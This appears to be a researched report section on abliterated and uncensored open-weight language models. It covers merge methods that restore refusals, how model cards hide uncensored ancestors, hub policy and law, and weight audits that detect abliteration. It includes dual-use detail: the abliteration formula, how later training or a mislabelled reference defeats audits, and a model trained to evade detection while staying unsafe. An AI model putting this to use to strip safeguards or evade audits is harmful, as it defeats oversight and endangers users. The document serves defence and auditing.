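Hammoud and colleagues proposed a fix along with their warning. They generated example data for safety and for the skills they wanted, then used it to optimize how they combined the parent models. This takes more work than ordinary merging because someone has to repeat the optimization for each new merge.

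Others have looked for methods that need no extra data. Ma and colleagues built one called SubSafe-Merge. It compares an official model with an abliterated copy to find the directions that the abliteration changed, then removes those directions from every task vector before adding it:

θ(merge) = θ(official) + λ(τ − ddᵀτ)

This is the abliteration formula again, applied to the task vector instead of the model. It stops the new parent from altering what the official model writes along d. At a weight of 0.6, it changed the merges' compliance rates as follows:

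| Official model | Unmerged | Ordinary merge with abliterated copy | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 46% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 31% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 59% | 48% |

Scores on school mathematics stayed the same or rose slightly. But the method removes everything the abliterated parent had to contribute, because the term in brackets is zero when the parent's task vector is τ = −ddᵀW. Apart from small leftovers, the merged model is the official model, so matching the official model's refusal rate and arithmetic scores doesn't show that the merge succeeded.

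The same applies to SafeMERGE, a method by Djuhera and colleagues that leaves out whole blocks of weights that look unsafe. When Ma and colleagues tried it on the Qwen merge, it dropped 57 of 339 blocks and reduced compliance to 17 percent. An abliteration that edits the embedding matrix and two matrices in each of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers changes 2 × 28 + 1 = 57 matrices, so SafeMERGE presumably dropped exactly the edited ones.

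A harder and more useful test would use a parent that someone had abliterated and then trained to write fiction, and check whether the merged model keeps both the official model's refusals and the parent's skill at fiction. There is some reason to expect the fiction skill to survive. Task vectors for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law had only about 0.1 percent of their squared magnitude along the directions that SubSafe-Merge removes, so it should leave such skills nearly untouched.

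The method does much worse when the uncensored parent was made with a different procedure. Merged with Josiefied v2, Qwen answered 62 percent of the requests, and SubSafe-Merge reduced that only to 42 percent. With Orion, compliance fell only from 47 to 45 percent, because fine-tuning had removed the refusals through changes that the method doesn't examine. SubSafe-Merge also couldn't repair the milder harm from an adapter trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. That adapter raised Qwen's compliance from 20 to 28 percent, and the rate was 29 percent after the attempted repair.

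Another approach adds something that encourages refusals instead of removing what suppresses them. MergeAlign, described in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, combines a specialist model's task vector with one that represents safety training. In Llama 3 models specialized in medicine and finance, this made answers substantially safer with little or no loss of expertise. The method doesn't require knowing how the refusals disappeared, so it should be better suited to a parent like Orion. However, it was tested on specialist models that had lost some safety by accident, not on deliberately uncensored ones.

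Yang and colleagues used merging to train safer assistants from the start. They compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing training data, aiming for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless at once. Merging generally did better, and their own method beat the data mixtures by 2 to 5 percent.

These methods are only useful to someone who wants the merged model to refuse, and many people choose an uncensored parent because they don't want refusals. People like Driftwood's maker, who may want a good storyteller and not care much about refusals, are the most likely to benefit, but they would first have to know that one of the parents was abliterated.

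## Do model cards disclose an uncensored ancestor?

People who build on an uncensored model often name it on the new model's card, partly because merging tools list the parents for them. They are much less likely to explain how it may affect the new model's refusals. Nobody has measured how often they omit this explanation, or how often they omit the parent too.

### Thinner cards and missing labels

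The best general evidence comes from Laufer and colleagues, who collected records of 1.86 million models and any available model cards. About 67 percent of the models had a card, and the median card was 238 words long. Almost all models with a recorded parent or child had one, though some of those cards were only a few characters long.

On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derived models had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically." The phrase appeared on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or quantized copies, so Laufer and colleagues suspect that training software adds it.

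A warning about refusals could easily get lost this way, but card length doesn't measure how often that happens, because a maker can disclose an abliterated parent in under ten words and a long card can consist entirely of benchmark scores. Laufer and colleagues also didn't look for statements about refusals. They could compare a card only with the card of a recorded parent, so the comparison excludes models whose makers left the parent field blank, which are the models that matter most here.

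Two figures from 10a Labs look more relevant. In its collection of uncensored models, 21 percent of the 3,471 originals, or about 730, had no metadata indicating how their makers had removed the refusals. The researchers couldn't determine the origin of 6.3 percent of all 12,360 repositories.

The 21 percent figure counts cards that don't disclose the technique used to uncensor the model. It includes cards that describe a model only as "uncensored", although that is what a user most needs to know. Most of the models in the collection probably advertised that they were uncensored, because they were included after a search and a classifier had identified them as such.

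The 6.3 percent refers to repositories whose original official family, such as Llama or Qwen, is unknown. Most are repackaged copies of models with invented names and no parent listed. A copy can be openly uncensored and still have an unknown origin. Conversely, if the hypothetical model Tavernkeeper were in the collection and its card mentioned only Heron, its origin would count as known, although nobody could see that an abliterated model came in between.

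Both figures would omit most models whose cards don't disclose an uncensored ancestor, because a keyword search would be unlikely to find them.

### NeuralDaredevil and its children

The cards themselves are more informative. Makers can give three levels of disclosure:

- **Full disclosure:** the card names the uncensored parent and explains that it doesn't refuse, or that the new model doesn't.
- **Parent named without comment:** the uncensored model is in a list of parents, but there is no explanation of what that means.
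- **No mention:** neither the uncensored model nor its lack of refusals appears.

Labonne's NeuralDaredevil-8B belongs to a family that begins with the merge Daredevil-8B, which Labonne abliterated using FailSpy's notebook. Featherless' listing *Daredevil 8B abliterated* (May 26, 2024) describes the abliterated model as uncensored, names its parent and recommends it for uses that don't require alignment.

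The third step was preference training, on pairs of better and worse replies. The card for the resulting model, *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, names the abliterated parent, explains that the training repaired the damage from abliteration, calls the new model "an excellent uncensored model," and suggests using it for role-play. This disclosure is full and clear to a reader. Its only flaw is a missing "B" in the parent's name, which could cause a program looking for an exact match to miss it.

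Disclosure gets weaker once other people or file formats are involved. Labonne uploaded a compressed copy, *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated-GGUF*, without a model card. The copy's name still included "abliterated," which would warn users who knew the word.

The account cstr made *llama3-8b-spaetzle-v37* by using DARE-TIES to merge NeuralDaredevil and an Arabic-language Llama 3 model into an earlier spaetzle model. The new model's name doesn't include NeuralDaredevil, but its card lists the starting model, both added models, the merge method and the weight of each addition (NeuralDaredevil got half the weight of the Arabic model). The card doesn't mention refusals.

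This card is more useful to an expert than many longer ones because it gives the merge method and the weights, and the effect of an abliterated parent depends on both. NeuralDaredevil's small weight suggests that many refusals may have survived, although nobody seems to have tested that. A reader who just wants a chatbot that speaks Arabic will see a list of names and numbers, and may not know what "abliterated" means.

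The word could also disappear from the card one generation later. The spaetzle models form a numbered series, with some built on earlier ones. If cstr used version 37 as the only parent of a later version, the new card could correctly list only version 37. A reader would then have to open version 37's card to find the abliterated grandparent, even though no one had concealed it.

Other merges follow the same pattern. lemon07r's *NeuralMahou* starts from NeuralDaredevil, and its card introduces it with the merging tool's standard sentence about "a merge of pre-trained language models." That sentence is misleading because NeuralDaredevil had already been through instruction training, merging, abliteration and preference training.

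ultimate-llama-merged has NeuralDaredevil and two other abliterated models as its parents. The hosting page for *ultimate-llama-merged* names all three, then recommends the merge as "a versatile base" for language tasks. The page also spells out DARE-TIES as "Disentangled and Aligned Representation Ensemble for Task-Independent Embedding Spaces," which isn't what the letters stand for. Whoever or whatever wrote this description evidently didn't understand the merge method, so it would be unwise to rely on it for the model's safety.

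### A Dolphin among seven parents

Dolphin models are easier to overlook because their names don't contain "uncensored" or "abliterated." Another of Labonne's merges, *ChimeraLlama-3-8B-v3*, starts from the pretrained Llama 3 and adds seven models, including Meta's official assistant and Dolphin 2.9. The card lists all seven without comment, so readers must already know what a Dolphin model is. The card for the 70-billion-parameter Dolphin 2.9, by contrast, includes a warning.

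The merge may still refuse quite often, because the official assistant and several other parents could have contributed refusals. Featherless' *ChimeraLlama 3 8B v3* names three of the seven parents as examples, including Dolphin, and describes the merge as suitable for a broad range of conversational uses. That recommendation may be right, but there is no way to tell without a refusal rate.

The user CultriX then compressed the merge and published it as *ChimeraLlama-3-8B-v3-Q6_K-GGUF*. The card's text correctly names ChimeraLlama as the source and refers readers to the original card for details. But the parent field lists the seven models that went into ChimeraLlama instead of ChimeraLlama itself, probably because the conversion tool copied the original's metadata without updating it.

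This is technically an error, because the seven models are the copy's grandparents. A list of several parents normally means a merge, so the hub might display the copy as one. But if the field had correctly named ChimeraLlama, the copy's parent, a reader of this card would have seen no sign of Dolphin.

| Model | What it is | Uncensored ancestor | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daredevil-8B-abliterated | Abliterated merge | None, its maker removed the refusals | Full |
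| NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated | Preference-trained model | Daredevil-8B-abliterated | Full |
| NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated-GGUF | Compressed copy | NeuralDaredevil | No card, only the name |
| llama3-8b-spaetzle-v37 | Merge | NeuralDaredevil | Named without comment |
| NeuralMahou | Merge | NeuralDaredevil | Named without comment |
| ultimate-llama-merged | Merge | NeuralDaredevil and two other abliterated models | Named without comment |
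| ChimeraLlama-3-8B-v3 | Merge | Dolphin 2.9 | Named without comment |
| ChimeraLlama-3-8B-v3-Q6_K-GGUF | Compressed copy | Dolphin 2.9, through ChimeraLlama | Named without comment |

These examples aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common each level of disclosure is. They all date from the Llama 3 era, and most are merges. They are also the easy ones to find, because the search for a model's descendants relies on cards that name it. A search for NeuralDaredevil misses any descendant whose maker never mentioned it, which likely explains why the table has no clear example of "no mention." The re-upload of Dolphin's Venice edition comes close, since it lists only Mistral's pretrained base as its parent.

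The merges suggest that automatic text isn't always bad for disclosure. A merging tool needs the names or locations of the models it combines, so it can list them without relying on the maker's memory or goodwill. It has no data on which of them refuse requests, so a maker who publishes its output unedited discloses the parents without mentioning refusals, as happened in most of these merges. Fine-tuning software may also have the parent's name, but when someone trains a model from a local folder, the card can easily end up naming the folder instead.

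Labels can also wrongly describe a model as abliterated. DreamFast compares 23 supposedly abliterated versions of Google's model in *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* and writes that "some are not abliterations at all." A card that claims an uncensored ancestor is good evidence of what the maker believes, but the maker may be mistaken or repeating someone else's claim.

### What Hugging Face requires

Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to name a model's parent, let alone an uncensored ancestor further back. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has an optional line, "Finetuned From Model", for a link to the model that the new one is based on. An uploader who filled in every line would still disclose only the parent.

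ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces some of the site's upload rules in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. They ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Both rules concern harmful purposes or outputs. A model that has merely stopped refusing wasn't necessarily designed for hacking, even if it will write malware on request.

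Another rule in the same policy comes closer to covering uncensored models. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes it as requiring people to take "appropriate steps" before uploading to reduce the likelihood of their content being used to produce child sexual abuse material or material promoting terrorism. The rule covers what a model could be used for, whatever its maker intended, and removing a model's refusals plainly increases that risk. But ConductAtlas labels the rule as one for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. The rule also doesn't require people to disclose the risk they must reduce.

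Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains the policy in terms of consent, both to what users see on the site and to how content represents people. Refusals were not the policy's main concern.

In practice, Hugging Face has tolerated openly uncensored models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026. In early October, Hugging Face removed an abliterated version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that was advertised in its name for offensive cyber operations. Another abliterated version by the same maker, without those words in its name, stayed up, but users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The maker reports that this version refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

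If Hugging Face judges a model by its advertised purpose, makers who want to avoid removal could have a reason to describe their models vaguely on their cards, or not at all. But one removal doesn't establish a pattern, and the company hasn't been consistent. Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 derivative still on the site whose page describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity, and whose makers claim it has produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not others.

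The model card of a descendant like Tavernkeeper can omit an uncensored ancestor without breaking any of these rules. Its maker designed the model for fantasy dialogue, and no rule requires disclosing changes made to its parent models' own ancestors.

### Licences and European law

Model licences place duties on people who make or share derived models, but those duties concern legal terms, not behaviour. Laufer and colleagues quote a clause from Google's Gemma licence that requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a model derived from it to include a copy of the licence. The licence also forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots. A role-play model descended from an abliterated Gemma could break that restriction, but its maker could comply with the copy requirement without mentioning the abliteration.

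Many makers don't pass on the parent's licence terms. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 recorded links between parent and child models and found that the licences differed in about 15 percent of them, or about 48,000. When models descended from a Gemma-licensed parent had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are permissive and don't have Gemma's restrictions on use. They suggest that the community's preference for openness outweighs any fear of being sued.

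Changing a model's licence can also remove evidence of its origin. If a model has an invented name and no listed parent, the label "gemma" in its licence field may be the only sign of where it came from, and even that identifies only Google. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires a derived model's name to begin with "Llama 3," which credits Meta but doesn't identify any intermediate developer who removed the refusals. Apache 2.0 comes a little closer to requiring that disclosure, because people who distribute modified files must include a notice that they changed them, but a notice saying only "I changed these files" would be enough.

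The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them. Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 propose that someone who modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of a fixed threshold, which for most models is 10²³ operations.

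Nearly everybody who uncensors a model falls far below this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so for a model with 8 billion weights, a third of 10²³ operations corresponds to

(0.33 × 10²³) / (6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 700 billion tokens

Several thousand fantasy dialogues might contain a few million tokens, about a hundred thousand times too few to reach the threshold. Abliteration and merging normally involve no training, so they fall even further below it, unless a regulator counted the computing power that others used to train a merge's parent models.

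The guidelines apply to hardly any of the people in a family like Heron's. The Act also exempts most openly licensed models from the main documentation duties, so even a maker who passed the threshold might not have to write much. The Act places separate duties on providers of finished AI systems, so it is more likely to affect a company that builds a product on the model and sells it in Europe, though that company may be the only party that doesn't know about the abliteration.

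### Does the omission matter if anyone can remove refusals?

One could object that concern about disclosure in model cards is pointless. A person who wants a model that will help with a crime can search for "uncensored" and pick from thousands, or use Heretic to make one in minutes. A merged model with an undisclosed abliterated ancestor gives that person nothing new.

This argument is mostly right about criminals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is different. That is a reasonable reply to people who think hosting uncensored models does no harm, but it isn't a reason to want better model cards, because clear labels would, if anything, make uncensored models easier for criminals to find.

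The case for disclosure depends on people who weren't looking for an uncensored model. For example, a small company might build a homework helper for Arabic-speaking teenagers. It picks a merge that writes good Arabic, sees "Llama 3" in the name and assumes the merge refuses roughly the same requests as Meta's model. The company would find no reason to doubt this on the model card unless it recognised the name of one of the parent models. A teenager could then ask the homework helper something dangerous and get a full answer.

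Several things have to go wrong for this to happen:

1. The developer doesn't learn about the uncensored ancestor, or doesn't understand what it means.
2. The lack of refusals has survived the later training and merging.
3. The product has no other safeguard, such as a separate filter.
4. Nobody tests the model on harmful requests before launch.

Each of these is plausible on its own. The second is far from certain, since an abliterated model can start refusing again after ordinary fine-tuning, and a merge can dilute the edit. The fourth would be careless with any open model. Official models also answer some harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even if it has no uncensored ancestor. A developer who relies on a clean ancestry instead of testing may therefore miss harmful behavior that proper testing will catch, whatever its cause.

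No one appears to have documented a case in which a company or researcher unknowingly deployed a descendant of an uncensored model and harm followed. The available evidence on applications suggests that developers choose these models knowingly. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but considered the lack of safeguards deliberate in both groups. Most people who use Dolphin or a huihui-ai model presumably know that it is uncensored.

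But 10a Labs found those applications by searching for the names of known uncensored models and related terms. The homework helper would contain neither, so a search like this can't show how common such products are, or whether they exist at all. A real case would also be hard to recognise. Someone would have to notice the bad answer, suspect the model instead of the prompt, trace its parents through several cards and publish the embarrassing result. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, and the argument about unwitting builders still rests on plausibility.

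The closest example of how a developer could build on an uncensored model without realizing it comes from hosting services. A customer might choose ultimate-llama-merged because its page recommends it as a versatile base. The page also names the model's three abliterated parents, but that discloses the ancestry only to customers who know what "abliterated" means, and nobody seems to have asked developers whether they do.

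The omission could mislead researchers in a similar way, which would be a real problem even if it harmed nobody. Suppose a researcher compares Tavernkeeper with the official Heron to find out whether role-play training weakens refusals. Tavernkeeper refuses less, and the researcher attributes this to the fantasy dialogues. If Tavernkeeper's card had mentioned Heron-Abliterated, its ancestor two generations back, the researcher would have chosen a different model or comparison.

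A useful model card would name the uncensored ancestor and give the model's own measured refusal rate. The name alone could put people off a descendant that refuses harmful requests well, or lead someone who wants an uncensored model to pick one that refuses. Disclosure would take little effort. Tavernkeeper's card, for example, could say "Descended from Heron-Abliterated through Driftwood; declined 41 of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench." Tavernkeeper's maker may not know about Heron-Abliterated if Driftwood's card left it out, but anyone with the weights can measure the refusal rate.

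## Can an undisclosed uncensored ancestor be detected?

Someone with the weights of both a model and the official model it came from can often detect an undisclosed abliterated ancestor. An ancestor like Dolphin is harder to detect unless its own weights are available for comparison. Finding or not finding such an ancestor doesn't establish whether the model now refuses harmful requests.

A model's refusal rate does not reliably show whether it has an uncensored ancestor. Tavernkeeper, an invented role-play model, could descend from Heron-Abliterated and still decline 90 of 100 harmful requests because its later training data contained refusals. A model with no uncensored ancestor could answer most of those requests if an ordinary mathematics adapter had weakened its refusals. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) examined 71 public models labeled as uncensored, and 14 of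 them still refused.

### What abliteration does to a matrix

An auditor can look for two signs of full abliteration: the edited matrix's output has no component along the refusal direction d, and the difference between the edited and original matrices has rank one.

The table uses the matrix with columns (2, 1) and (0, 3), and d = (0.6, 0.8). It shows the matrix after abliteration, after an equal merge of the abliterated and original versions, and after light fine-tuning of the abliterated version. The last column is the share of the difference, by squared magnitude, that a single rank-one matrix can account for.

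| Version | Columns | Units of d in each column | Original minus this version | Rank-one share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1), (0, 3) | 2, 2.4 | None | None |
| Abliterated | (0.8, −0.6), (−1.44, 1.08) | 0, 0 | (1.2, 1.6), (1.44, 1.92) | 100% |
| Half-and-half merge | (1.4, 0.2), (−0.72, 2.04) | 1, 1.2 | (0.6, 0.8), (0.72, 0.96) | 100% |
| Abliterated, then lightly fine-tuned | (0.83, −0.61), (−1.46, 1.10) | 0.01, 0.004 | (1.17, 1.61), (1.46, 1.90) | 99.98% |

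The merged matrix writes half as much along d as the original, so a search for matrices that write almost nothing along d would miss it, but its difference from the original still has rank one. The fine-tuned matrix still writes very little along d, though its difference from the original is only approximately rank one.

An example this small makes the rank-one share look better than it should, because the share can't fall below 50 percent in a two-column matrix. Real matrices have thousands of columns, and ordinary fine-tuning usually spreads its changes over many ranks.

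How much later training it takes to hide an abliteration depends on how much each changes the model's weights. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared public models with their official originals. Most abliterations had changed the weight matrices by about 2 to 3 percent of their magnitude. Two models trained with small adapters had changed by 0.4 and 0.7 percent, and Hermes 3, a general-purpose fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, had changed by 6.3 percent.

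These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose an abliteration changed a matrix with 4,096 rows by 2.2 percent, and that later training then changed it in ways unrelated to the edit, spread evenly over all directions:

| Size of the later change | Rank-one share of the difference from the official model | Amount written along d, compared with the official model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 91% | 0.5% |
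| 6.3% | 11% | 4.5% |

After heavy training, most of the difference from the official model would come from training, so the rank-one share would be low. But the matrix would still write very little along d. Real training may change the matrix more along d than along other directions. Across the experiments by Glass and colleagues, the change along d was 2.9 times as large as the change along a random direction, but a ratio of that size would raise the second row only to about 13 percent. If the auditor knows d, measuring what the matrices write along it should therefore work for longer than measuring rank.

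### Ancestry after refusals have returned

Glass and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning reversed less than 1 percent of the abliteration edit, even in models that had started refusing again. Comparing weights could therefore reveal an abliterated ancestor in a model that now passes every refusal test.

One of Hurtado's controls supports this. Hurtado trained an abliterated model to give extended refusals, the defence that Abu Shairah and colleagues had proposed. The model's refusal rate rose from 12 to 100 percent, while the rank-one share stayed at 100 percent, presumably measured against the official model. Hurtado saw this as a weakness because the weight measurement couldn't distinguish a model that had lost its refusals from one that had regained them, but the same property is an advantage for tracing ancestry.

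But Hurtado and Glass and colleagues made these models for their experiments. Nobody appears to have tested the inference on real descendants, such as community role-play models known to have been trained from an abliterated parent.

### An audit of 44 public models

Huang and colleagues built an automatic audit based on the properties of abliterated matrices. In November 2026 they reported results for 44 public models from six families. Of these, 23 were abliterated and 21 were ordinary derivatives made by fine-tuning, preference training, distillation or adding an adapter to the weights.

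The audit compares a model with its official original on an ordinary processor, in under 15 seconds. It examines the matrices that write to the residual stream in five layers from the middle half of the model, looking for four features:

1. The change to a matrix is close to rank one.
2. The attention and MLP matrices in the same layer changed along the same direction.
3. The change subtracts what the original matrix wrote along that direction. This holds for an abliteration of any strength, while ordinary training tends to make changes unrelated to what was there before.
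4. The smallest amount that the matrix writes along any direction has dropped sharply.

The audit includes the last feature because some makers rescale a matrix after abliterating it, which spreads the difference over many ranks. For example, the rank-one share was only 1.4 percent in Labonne's abliterated Llama 3.1 8B. The audit combines the features into a score for each layer and takes the median of the five layers. A matrix can score highly without having all four features.

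Every abliterated model scored at least 0.0915 and every ordinary one at most 0.0292, so a cut-off between those values gives no misses and no false alarms. The table shows how many abliterated models each test detected when Huang and colleagues set its cut-off high enough to avoid false alarms.

| Test | Abliterated models caught |
|---|---|
| Size of the change | 1 of 23 |
| Rank-one share of each matrix on its own | 17 of 23 |
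| A direction along which a matrix writes almost nothing | 0 of 23 |
| Combined audit | 23 of 23 |

With less strict cut-offs, the size test flagged 9 of the 21 ordinary models, and the test for a nearly unused direction flagged 17. Size is a poor indicator because abliteration usually changes a model less than a thorough fine-tune does. A coding model from Alibaba, for instance, differed from its reference by 127 percent.

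A perfect result on 44 models still leaves room for error. Even if the 21 ordinary models were a random sample, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 13 percent would be consistent with seeing no false alarms. The separation also depends on one difficult case. Of the 23 abliterated models, 22 scored 0.88 or more, but a Phi-3.5 model with a more complicated edit scored 0.0915. A cut-off of 0.1 chosen in advance would have missed it.

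The audit also tested abliterated models themselves and left the effects of later fine-tuning to future work. If the rough calculation above is right, a descendant with as much later training as Hermes 3 would score about 0.1, which is higher than any ordinary model in the audit but close to the score of the abliterated model that was hardest to detect.

### A larger audit with more errors

Hurtado's audit covered 57 uncensored models and 37 ordinary ones, including nine merges. It combines the rank-one share with the gap between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, measured along the official model's refusal direction. This gap is normally wide. If it has nearly closed in the model under test, that model has probably lost the mechanism for refusing.

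Each measurement makes up for a weakness in the other. The activation gap often misses models made with Heretic, which can remove several directions. The rank-one share detects those models but also flags some harmless edits. The gap alone scored 0.84, the rank-one share 0.90 and the combination 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

The audit caught 90 percent of uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11 percent of ordinary ones in model families that Hurtado had not used to set the cut-off. With a cut-off based on all the families, it flagged 2 of the 9 ordinary merges and 3 of the 26 ordinary fine-tunes. Merges seem to cause more false alarms, though nine merges are too few to be sure.

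An 11 percent false-alarm rate is tolerable when checking one suspicious model but a serious problem when scanning a whole hub. If 10 of 1,000 models were uncensored, the audit would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 109 of the other 990, so fewer than one flag in twelve would be correct. Hurtado recommends treating a flag as a reason for human review, not as grounds for rejecting the model.

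The audit is designed to detect models that are currently uncensored. Hurtado excluded the 14 models that still refused requests, so the audit's accuracy doesn't apply to descendants like Tavernkeeper whose refusals may have returned.

### Finding a parent that nobody listed

The audits require the auditor to know which official model to compare with. Other methods infer a model's relatives from its weights, regardless of what its model card lists. They work because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, while the weights of independently trained models are almost unrelated when compared number by number.

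Ritch's method, Spanner, describes each layer by the relationships it computes between tokens, so it can compare models of different sizes. Its distance runs from 0 to about 1.57. The median was 0.14 between a fine-tune and its parent, 0.15 between a merge and one of its parents, and 1.57 between unrelated models. Ritch missed one of 83 known parent-child pairs.

Ritch also checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two models looked unrelated to their listed parents, and several others were close to the listed parent but much closer to a different model. Eight models that listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent were at a distance of 0.287 from it and only 0.003 to 0.004 from its pretrained base. Ritch doesn't call these labels wrong.

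An undisclosed abliterated parent should be detectable in the same way. In the rough calculation, a descendant whose later training changed the weights by 0.7 percent would differ from its abliterated parent by 0.7 percent and from the official model by about 2.3 percent, which are easy to tell apart. If the later training changed the weights by 6.3 percent, the differences would be 6.3 and 6.7 percent, which are much harder to tell apart.

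In either case, the abliterated parent has to be among the models compared. If its maker has deleted it and nobody kept a copy, the official model will be the closest match, and the listed ancestry will look correct.

A developer who lists Heron as a model's parent when the real parent was Heron-Abliterated has named the grandparent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers false claims of this kind, in which someone presents a close relative as the parent. The paper focuses on people who want undeserved credit for a model.

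Spanner measures distance, so it can't determine which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this using a third relative. Imagine the weights as points on a map, with a parent at (0, 0) and two of its fine-tunes at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the two fine-tunes lie at right angles, so the cosine is 0. From the first fine-tune, the parent lies in the direction (−1, 0) and the other fine-tune in the direction (−1, 1), so the cosine is 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is therefore more likely to be the parent.

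This rule matched Hugging Face's records, which may contain errors, in 95.3 percent of decisions about 176 language models from 16 families. Li and colleagues also put five chains of successive fine-tunes in the correct order. The same approach could in principle place Heron-Abliterated between Heron and Tavernkeeper, but someone would have to adapt it first. It averages over every main kind of matrix in a layer, and abliteration changes only two of the usual seven. For the other five, comparing Heron with Heron-Abliterated would mean dividing zero by zero.

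Merges are harder to trace because they have several parents. *Witness Overlap* can show that a merge descends from the ancestor its parents share, but not which models were merged. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes another method, under which a merge of three models was recognizably similar to each of them. Such a similarity score would probably be high for both Heron and Heron-Abliterated, so it is better for identifying a model's family than for identifying its parent.

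The most promising method for merges is *modelDNA*, which samples each model's weights at fixed positions. Most merging methods are close to a weighted sum of the parent models, so a merge's samples are nearly the same weighted sum of its parents' samples. Solving for the coefficients of that sum gives the merge recipe. For one DARE-TIES merge, the estimated coefficients were within 0.011 of the published values.

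To find an abliterated parent this way, an auditor would have to include it among the candidates. Abliteration changes nearly every number in the matrices it edits, so the samples should contain enough information to distinguish Heron-Abliterated from Heron, though again nobody seems to have tried.

A company that offers a model only through an online service may not share the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead uses the probabilities that models assign to known texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and the model's descendants tend to inherit this increase. When the training examples were available, the method identified the correct parent 74 percent of the time, compared with about 13 to 17 percent for guessing. It doesn't cover merges, and it needs every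 model in the family. It probably wouldn't detect an abliteration either, because it relies on traces of training data and an abliteration has none.

### Where the weight test fails

The audits depend on comparing the suspect model with the right official model. Choosing the wrong one by mistake may not matter much. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 assistant with the pretrained base instead of the official assistant, the rank-one share fell from 100 to 77 percent, which was still enough to detect the edit. But if someone supplies another abliterated model as the "original," most of the difference disappears, and this defeated Hurtado's audit in both cases tested. An auditor should therefore get the official weights from the developer, not from whoever uploaded the derivative.

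Without the official weights, an auditor could look for directions along which the matrices write almost nothing. The 17 false alarms in the audit by Huang and colleagues show that checking one matrix at a time is unreliable. Looking for a direction that dozens of matrices share might work better for full ablations, but a partial edit doesn't leave such a direction. Huang and colleagues suggest developing tests that don't need the original weights.

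The auditor may also not know the right direction d, since editors differ in which directions they remove and how many. This is a smaller problem if the auditor has the official weights, because the columns of the difference between the two models' weights point along whatever direction the editor removed. Other changes from heavy fine-tuning or a merge could obscure that direction.

Uncensored fine-tunes such as Dolphin have no removed direction to look for. Hurtado measured a high rank-one share in six Qwen fine-tunes that became uncensored through ordinary training, so some may leave a trace, but it wouldn't identify Dolphin. The better approach is to compare a suspect model with known uncensored models. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion weights costs about $30 in computing, not counting downloads. At that rate, comparing all 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found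 would cost a hub roughly $100 if they were of similar size.

Finally, someone determined to hide an edit may succeed. Hurtado trained a small model to pass the audit, and it still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test requests. This kind of evasion takes deliberate effort, so it is less of a concern with hobbyists who just left a field blank.

### What to check before adopting a model

Someone thinking of using Tavernkeeper should start with the cheapest check:

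1. **Read the recorded parents.** Follow the parent field back to an official model and read each card on the way. An ancestor called "abliterated," or a Dolphin model, is enough reason to distrust any assumption about refusals. A clean record justifies very little, because the field is optional and nobody verifies it.

2. **Compare the weights.** Use a lineage method to find the closest official model, then compare the two. Full-precision weights are best, since Ritch found that 4-bit rounding alone moved a model by 0.26, further than a typical fine-tune. If many layers have lost the same direction, it is reasonable to conclude that someone abliterated the model or an ancestor, and to record this on the card. A borderline score justifies only a closer look. A negative result makes a recent, direct abliteration unlikely, but doesn't rule out a Dolphin ancestor or an abliterated model that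 contributed a small part of a merge.

3. **Send harmful and harmless requests.** Give the same requests to the candidate and the official model, using the system prompt and compressed copy that the finished product will use. The harmful requests should cover several subjects, because refusal rates can differ widely between them. Somebody should also read a sample of the replies to catch garbled or evasive ones. The harmless requests show whether the model refuses too much.

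The results of the third check apply only to this copy with these settings. If the model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, its refusal rate on similar requests is probably between about 83 and 94 percent. If it answers none of the 100, it could still comply with as many as 3 percent of similar requests. Anyone who fine-tunes or merges the model afterwards has to repeat the test.

A developer with time for only one check should send the test requests. They can detect a model that answers harmful requests for any reason, including a badly chosen mathematics adapter, though they reveal nothing about ancestry. Comparing the weights is more useful to a researcher who needs a control with no uncensored ancestor, or to a hub that wants to correct its records.
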